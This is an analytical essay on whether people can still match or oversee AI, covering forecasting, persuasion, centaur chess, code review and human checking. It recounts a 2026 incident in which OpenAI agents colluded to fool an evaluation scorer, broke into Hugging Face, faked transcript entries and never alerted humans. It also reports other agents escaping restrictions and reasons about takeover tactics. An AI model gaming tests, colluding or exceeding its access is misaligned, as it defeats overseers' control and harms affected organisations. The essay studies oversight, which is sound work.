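Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events. They predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This means ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of how well events can be predicted, though superforecasters may be close to it.

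The fairest test of the prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") against the ten best AI bots from a separate set of questions. In the spring of 2026 the two teams answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor's reference to teams requires. For a yes-or-no question that turns out to be yes, the score is

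bots' score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to yes ÷ probability the Pros gave to yes)

A score of 0 means the bots and the Pros did equally well. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they averaged −0.26 the following season. If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 49%, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 about 94% of the time.

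Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A larger team of bots would not have helped, since all 274 together scored −12.08. Adding forecasters seems to improve a forecast little when most of those added are mediocre.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that lasts about four months. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Entrants scored more points the closer their predictions were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. An AI had come third in the spring, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and AIs held five of the top ten places while the summer contest was still running.

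One win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the Pro tournament. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future compares results like these to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters in accuracy. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute warned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

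Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its criticisms are good. The superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. The AIs may also have copied market prices. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, was given the market price for each question, and its answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's Pros have beaten AI "by a large margin" in every contest, but this is no longer true of the 2026 results.

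In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the copying problem across all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Two forecasters who stay close to the same price will look equally good however good their own judgement is, so the market questions are a weak test of which is more skilled.

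Profits would be better evidence, because nobody can beat a market by copying it. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough traders, some will do very well by luck. Another company, FutureSearch, had made 6% since June.

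AI has clearly outperformed some people who make predictions as part of their jobs. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the best models did better than 346 managers at predicting which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The managers had no special training in forecasting, though, and the contest was about business.

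The forecasting half of the prediction has not failed yet. AI has caught up with a team of trained people but hasn't passed it. This is consistent with people being close to the limit, but also with AI improving steadily and happening to draw level in 2026. In the second case the tie would be brief, so the next few seasons should show which explanation is right.

AI forecasting is already much faster and cheaper than human forecasting, even if it never becomes more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, says its bot read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An AI planning a takeover could get thousands of forecasts as good as a superforecaster's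 for the price of one human forecast, though people with the same tools could too.

Forecasting contests mostly ask whether something will happen, but a planner also needs to know what will happen if they act. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, researchers at the institute thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. No one has properly tested AI on questions that take years to resolve, where the limits on planning in an unpredictable world matter most.

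### Persuasion

People are no longer better than AI at persuasion, at least in writing. The best evidence is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They cite a 2025 study of personalised debates with GPT-4 as an early sign that AI might match or surpass ordinary online workers, and they tested whether newer models could beat experts.

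In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved them.

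| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

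The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies they thought they could argue for best, and the most persuasive stood to win £1,000. The AI still changed people's views about 50% more than they did. In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly afterwards, but that could have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

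The AI won mainly by writing more. It sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's views, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

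People seem to be as persuasive as AI per word, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit of persuasive skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thought human slowness would rarely matter outside tasks like chess, and in these conversations it decided the result. The researchers had turned off copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the experiments did not test people with simple tools. A debater who could paste in prepared arguments might have done much better.

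In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each person they talked to could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The persuasive effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

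The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers by text, so the results may not extend to face-to-face meetings or to people who would never start such a conversation. A friend or trusted colleague might also be more persuasive than either kind of stranger.

### Getting people to act against their interests

None of these experiments shows that an AI can make people do something seriously bad for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test, in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Losing up to £1 is even weaker evidence. The experiments therefore don't refute their prediction about persuasion as they worded it, but the broader claim that AI would not beat experts at persuasion in general was wrong.

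A takeover might need an engineer to hand over a password or an officer to ignore an order. Either would risk prison and have many chances to change their mind after the conversation ended. Persuading them would be much harder than moving the average person 13 points on a question about government policy.

However, an AI might not have to persuade anyone to knowingly act against their interests. It could deceive the engineer about who was asking for the password, or pay the officer more than the job was worth. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs recruit some of their human allies with an honest promise of better treatment. People's suspicions had low accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which is more worrying for deception than the size of the shift in opinion, because deception works only if the target believes it.

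An AI could also approach a great many people. If, to use invented numbers, one person in 10,000 would agree to help and one in a hundred would report the approach, an AI that approached a million people would gain a hundred helpers, but the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. And if only fifty people had access to the system the AI wanted, the chance that any of them would agree to help would be about 0.5%. Mass persuasion is better suited to building an open political movement than to a secret plot. But a movement would have to last, and the effect of one conversation mostly disappears within months, so the AI would probably have to keep talking to its supporters, as chatbots with regular users already can.

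## Whether people still add to what AI does alone

The grandmasters and debaters who lost to AI had no AI to help them. People fighting a misaligned AI would have plenty of AI help, so whether they could keep pace depends partly on what they add to tools that may be better than they are. They might do part of the task well, choose what the task should be, or check the work before it takes effect. Most of the research is about skill at the task, and the longest record comes from chess.

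### Chess teams of people and engines

Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried a form of chess in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game to think and test ideas on the engine Fritz 5, and they drew the match 3–3. Kasparov concluded that if engines prevented mistakes, whoever reached a winning position would win.

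Online "freestyle" tournaments later let anyone enter with any engines and helpers. Players called a team of people and engines a centaur. Eight of the largest took place between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs who were experts in chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters. They didn't need to play better chess than their engines. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which engine to follow when several disagreed.

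*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those eight tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move. Their average error was slightly larger than the engines', mainly because of one set of engine matches in which the engines had more time than the teams did. People therefore seem to have added something in those years, though less than the tournament victories suggest.

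By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage in having a person on a chess team with a computer, and some writers say that people became useless at about that time. But Anson Williams and his helpers won a 30-player tournament in 2014, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Nickel (2014) says in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the field included specialists in pure computer chess, and that everyone could choose their own hardware and programs.

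One entrant, Alvin Alcala, had found a way to exploit engines that played without a person. They were predictable, so he could study their earlier games and prepare an opening that improved his chances. The tournament also rewarded reliability. Molina, who played in it, complained in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that some people missed games or left an engine to play alone, and that the top places went to whoever beat the weakest entrants most often. Williams's victory is therefore weak evidence that a person could still improve on an engine that someone had set up well.

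In 2017 the engine Zor won a similar tournament, and the best human-engine team came third. Kasparov still thought that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest computer. By 2024, according to Marginal Revolution, a program had taken over the person's main job of choosing which engine to follow.

In chess, people probably stopped adding much to the strength of engines between 2014 and 2017, nearly two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though this is only a rough estimate from a handful of tournaments. If other fields follow the same pattern, teams of people and AI will outperform AI alone for a while after AI overtakes individuals. That period could be much shorter where AI improves faster than chess engines did.

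### What is left in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, played the supercomputer Hydra in a match that lasted many months. He won two games and drew the third. People could still outplay the strongest machine if they had enough time. Slower games also favoured the human in Leela's handicap matches.

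A correspondence chess player still has to pick an opening, decide which lines deserve a week of computing, and choose between two engines that disagree. But strong engines have made most games end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether doing this well still makes a difference. When both sides play almost perfectly, better judgement can't produce a win. Buying more hardware might also help a player as much as good judgement does.

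Chess provides no evidence about whether people are needed to choose goals, because the rules fix the goal. It also provides only weak evidence about whether people are needed to check an AI's work, since the board shows who has won. Someone who cites centaurs (teams of a human and a chess engine) to argue that people will soon be irrelevant is generalising from a game in which people could contribute little besides skill.

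### A hundred experiments on teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

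The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made it worse by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
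| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference.

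Some simple statistics show how much a weaker partner could add. Suppose an AI and a person both estimate a number, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the AI's typical error is a and the person's is h, then

error with the best weighting = a × h ÷ √(a² + h²)

error with equal weighting = √(a² + h²) ÷ 2

| Person's typical error | Best weighting, compared with AI alone | Equal weighting, compared with AI alone |
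| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the AI's | 29% less error | 29% less error |
| Twice the AI's | 11% less | 12% more |
| Ten times the AI's | 0.5% less | 5 times as much |

A person who is twice as inaccurate as the AI can still improve its answers, but only if the team gives the person's answer about a fifth of the weight. A person who is ten times as inaccurate adds almost nothing, even with perfect weighting. AI systems learn from human writing, so they probably share some of people's mistakes, which would usually make the gains even smaller. In forecasting, the best bots have only just matched professionals, so combining their forecasts could still be well worthwhile.

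The experiments also mostly tested work unlike what today's AI agents do. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. On these, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. On tasks where people made something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, though that difference could have been due to chance. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Today's agents mostly do long, open-ended work, and people divide it up with them as they go.

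### Long tasks in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers work with coding agents. Over half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, or a researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted. But OpenAI says agents need "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks.

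The same figures mean that many long tasks succeeded with no intervention. Each hour of agent work is also getting less human attention. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day a person worked, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that no automatic score can guide. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

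The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers stepped in only to repair a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

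Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. The scores are low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar faults. But developers have since released stronger models, so the result may not last. In mid-2026, at least, people still added skill to open-ended research by judging which ideas deserved a proper test and when to give up on one.

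People had also chosen the questions. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence because a decision to cancel a project can fit in one sentence. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions. People could still choose the field and control the budget, but they would give up some of the choice of goals as well as the work.

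### Code that fewer people read

Programmers normally submit each set of changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of them.

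The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests the company used to make, 11 had no human reviewer, while later it made 310 and about 99 had none. The number without human review grew about nine-fold, although people also commented on more pull requests than before.

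This did no obvious harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss some defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They reveal even less about sabotage, since developers won't undo or fix a well-hidden flaw until they discover it.

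*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from programmers who ran fleets of agents. These programmers' work was already reviewed less than others' in early 2024, before such agents were in use, but the rate then was about 50%. Public code is only a rough guide to what happens inside the companies, where the most dangerous models are.

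AI can help with reviewing too. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but the results don't show that this eliminates the extra workload. AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

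### Control without greater skill

People who keep the power to refuse an AI's work may protect themselves even if they make the work slightly worse. A chess team that plays worse than an engine loses to it, but an arbiter can stop the game without being able to beat either player. In the hotel-review experiment, giving people the final decision lowered accuracy by four percentage points. A company might gladly accept that loss to keep control of a powerful system, though an army might not if its enemy let an AI decide alone.

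What they get in return depends on how well they can judge. Suppose a share b of an AI's proposals are harmful, and a reviewer stops a share d of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. Of the proposals that go ahead, the harmful share is

b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If 1% of an AI's proposals are harmful, and a human reviewer rejects 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the harmful share of what gets through falls to about 0.1%. The team gets slightly less done than the AI would alone and is much safer. But if the reviewer can't tell harmful proposals from harmless ones, they reject both at the same rate, and the harmful share stays at 1% however many they reject. They can then reduce the harm only by getting less done.

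Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers show how hard it is to know which case applies. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. This suggests that AI may be better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The human graders were more trustworthy because they had spent months on the same questions, and little AI work will have reviewers like that.

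Even poor checking can be useful against a plan with many parts. Suppose reviewers notice one in ten of the planted flaws in the changes they review. If people review 68% of changes, they have about a 7% chance of noticing the flaw in a plan that needs only one, but a 76% chance of noticing at least one in a plan that needs twenty. If they review only 30%, the second figure falls to 46%. These figures assume that each discovery is independent, and noticing a flaw helps much less if everyone takes it for an ordinary mistake.

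Barak and Edelman are hopeful about checking because engineers and scientists produce work that others can evaluate "on its own merits". Software, one of their main examples, is already straining human reviewers. They also suggest that people with AI tools could rely less on reading code and make much more use of formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program meets an exact specification. A simple, trusted program can check such a proof, even one written by a misaligned AI. People would then have to get the specification right, because a proof doesn't protect against a harm that nobody thought to rule out.

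## How well AIs and people have coordinated

Checking an AI's work gets much harder if other AIs help it deceive the checker. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that their developer had tried to keep apart organised themselves to cheat on a test and broke into a real company in the process. People took weeks to work out what was happening, then responded within days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

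Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the attack, published a long technical report on it on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another long account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

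To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

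Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent that had given up on solving its task properly realised that it could leave messages on an internal service that other agents were using, and it asked for ideas there. Three hours later 53 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

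Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. Some thought private data at Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company, and by 12 July they had broken into much of its infrastructure.

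Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. They had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to check its work in detail. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents. One of the people who wrote Hugging Face's own account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

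As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer never read the agents' records, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

### How the agents worked together

The agents soon formed something like an organisation. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, and divided the work among hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents made rules about who could change shared tools and let others veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could verify who sent them. Of the 533 agents using the board when the attack began to grow rapidly, over 90% quickly joined it.

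Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own tests, because the results would help the others. Other agents sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. This counts against Barak and Edelman's expectation that an AI rewarded for each task separately would not sacrifice one task to do better on others. But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, so they thought they were giving up very little.

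The agents also made many mistakes. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote each other's work or confidently predicted events that never happened. Hundreds spent days trying to fool a scorer without finding out that the scorer didn't work as they thought.

None of the agents tried to alert a person, though a human conspiracy of this size would probably have had an informer. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One agent did recognise the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to data, because it considered this manipulative.

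Most of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model and could read each other's messages, so they didn't decide independently. If they had, and none had informed, each one's chance of informing would probably be below 0.25%. At that rate, a plot by fifty AIs would have at most a 12% chance of exposure, compared with 92% if each had a 5% chance of informing. Some of the agents thought they had no way to contact anyone. Developers could give agents an easy way to report wrongdoing, which would at least show whether they stayed silent because they had nobody to tell.

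### How far the cooperation would extend

The incident shows that AIs can cooperate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. It is much better evidence about copies of one model than about AIs from rival companies, which Karnofsky thought might struggle to coordinate. Two different models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model, did work together, but OpenAI made both.

The agents also had an aim that was unusually easy to share. They were all taking the same test, and a trick that worked for one would work for many. An agent that passed had no reason to stop others from passing. AIs seizing power might disagree about what to do with it, and they would have to keep cooperating for much longer than five days.

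OpenAI's later research suggests that the behaviour came partly from training. The company had taught its models to share work through an official tool, and some had learned to improvise when that tool was unavailable. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, it found that unauthorised communication was about as common at the end as at the beginning, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply.

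The agents' behavior also depended on their circumstances. OpenAI built a new test of how often models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when they had more time for their task. A model that is fairly safe in one setting can therefore be dangerous in another. The lower rate is encouraging for ordinary use, but developers often do their research without those protections, and they keep their most capable models in those research settings.

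Nobody tried hard to stop the agents during the attack. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. One of them mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait. An AI fighting for control would presumably have prepared for losing access.

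Still, the behaviour was hard to get rid of. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents were exchanging messages within about 20 hours of the tests restarting. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the internal service. The later agents could do this without a shared plan because they had similar tasks and the material was useful to them.

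### How quickly people noticed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the same test. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the activity.

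A week later the agents overloaded the internal service and it stopped working. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, and fixed the flaws it knew about. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not at first suspect itself. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, while following up a separate alarm, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

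| From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | about 8 weeks |
| Staff trace an alarm to agents taking the test | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 23 days |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face locks them out | about 2 days |
| Hugging Face locks them out | Hugging Face tells the public | 3 days |
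| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells the public | 1 day |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the model | 9 days |

OpenAI took much longer to understand the problem than to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, so more alarms would not have been enough. In June, someone correctly traced the activity to the agents but still thought it was safe to let them continue.

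Another case took longer to discover. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agents gained access in June, but nobody discovered it until August, and the government heard about it only in September, about three months after the hack.

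People did better in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In that test, the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the program, rejected malicious code. A maintainer can reject such code without knowing who is behind it or what else they are planning. But this protection requires someone to review the code, and people are reviewing a shrinking share of the code that AI writes.

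Even after the Hugging Face attack, people needed AI to understand it. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the known cases were small experiments.

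The investigators had other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to concentrate on one week in July. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. A commenter on an online copy of the investigation wanted investigators to have the kind of access that air-accident investigators have. Before this investigation came out, METR had called for broader ones that would also trace bad behaviour to a model's training. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

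### Pauses and agreements

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. In August it also paused some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It was releasing new models again by November.

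These pauses delayed OpenAI while its rivals continued to work, so they are evidence against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more lasting measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. A company can let evaluators in without taking the risk of slowing down alone and losing its lead.

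On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

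The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date. One of the promised controls is meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

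The accord has therefore led to definite commitments, but the deadline for minimum standards is four months after the signing. If progress continues at its recent pace, the standards will have to control models that can do tasks about twice as long as those the companies' models could do at the signing.

### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. This could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. A researcher quoted by The Straits Times points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. An AI could exploit that suspicion by making each country blame the other.

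The channel would work only if both sides knew when to use it. An investor quoted in the same article asks what counts as an incident and who will answer on each side. OpenAI's delay raises another problem, because a government can't warn another about an AI until its own companies know that the AI is responsible.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders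 agree on human control of military SI*.

A general promise to involve people might have very little effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries defined which decisions people must make.

In the same week, just before the summit, the United States tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips, and analysts expected China to respond in kind to further restrictions, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Brookings Institution researcher told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

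American politicians disagree as well. VOA reports that Trump opposes any regulation that would "stifle" the technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party won both chambers of Congress in November, but one member's support is not enough to pass a law.

### Alarm and concealment

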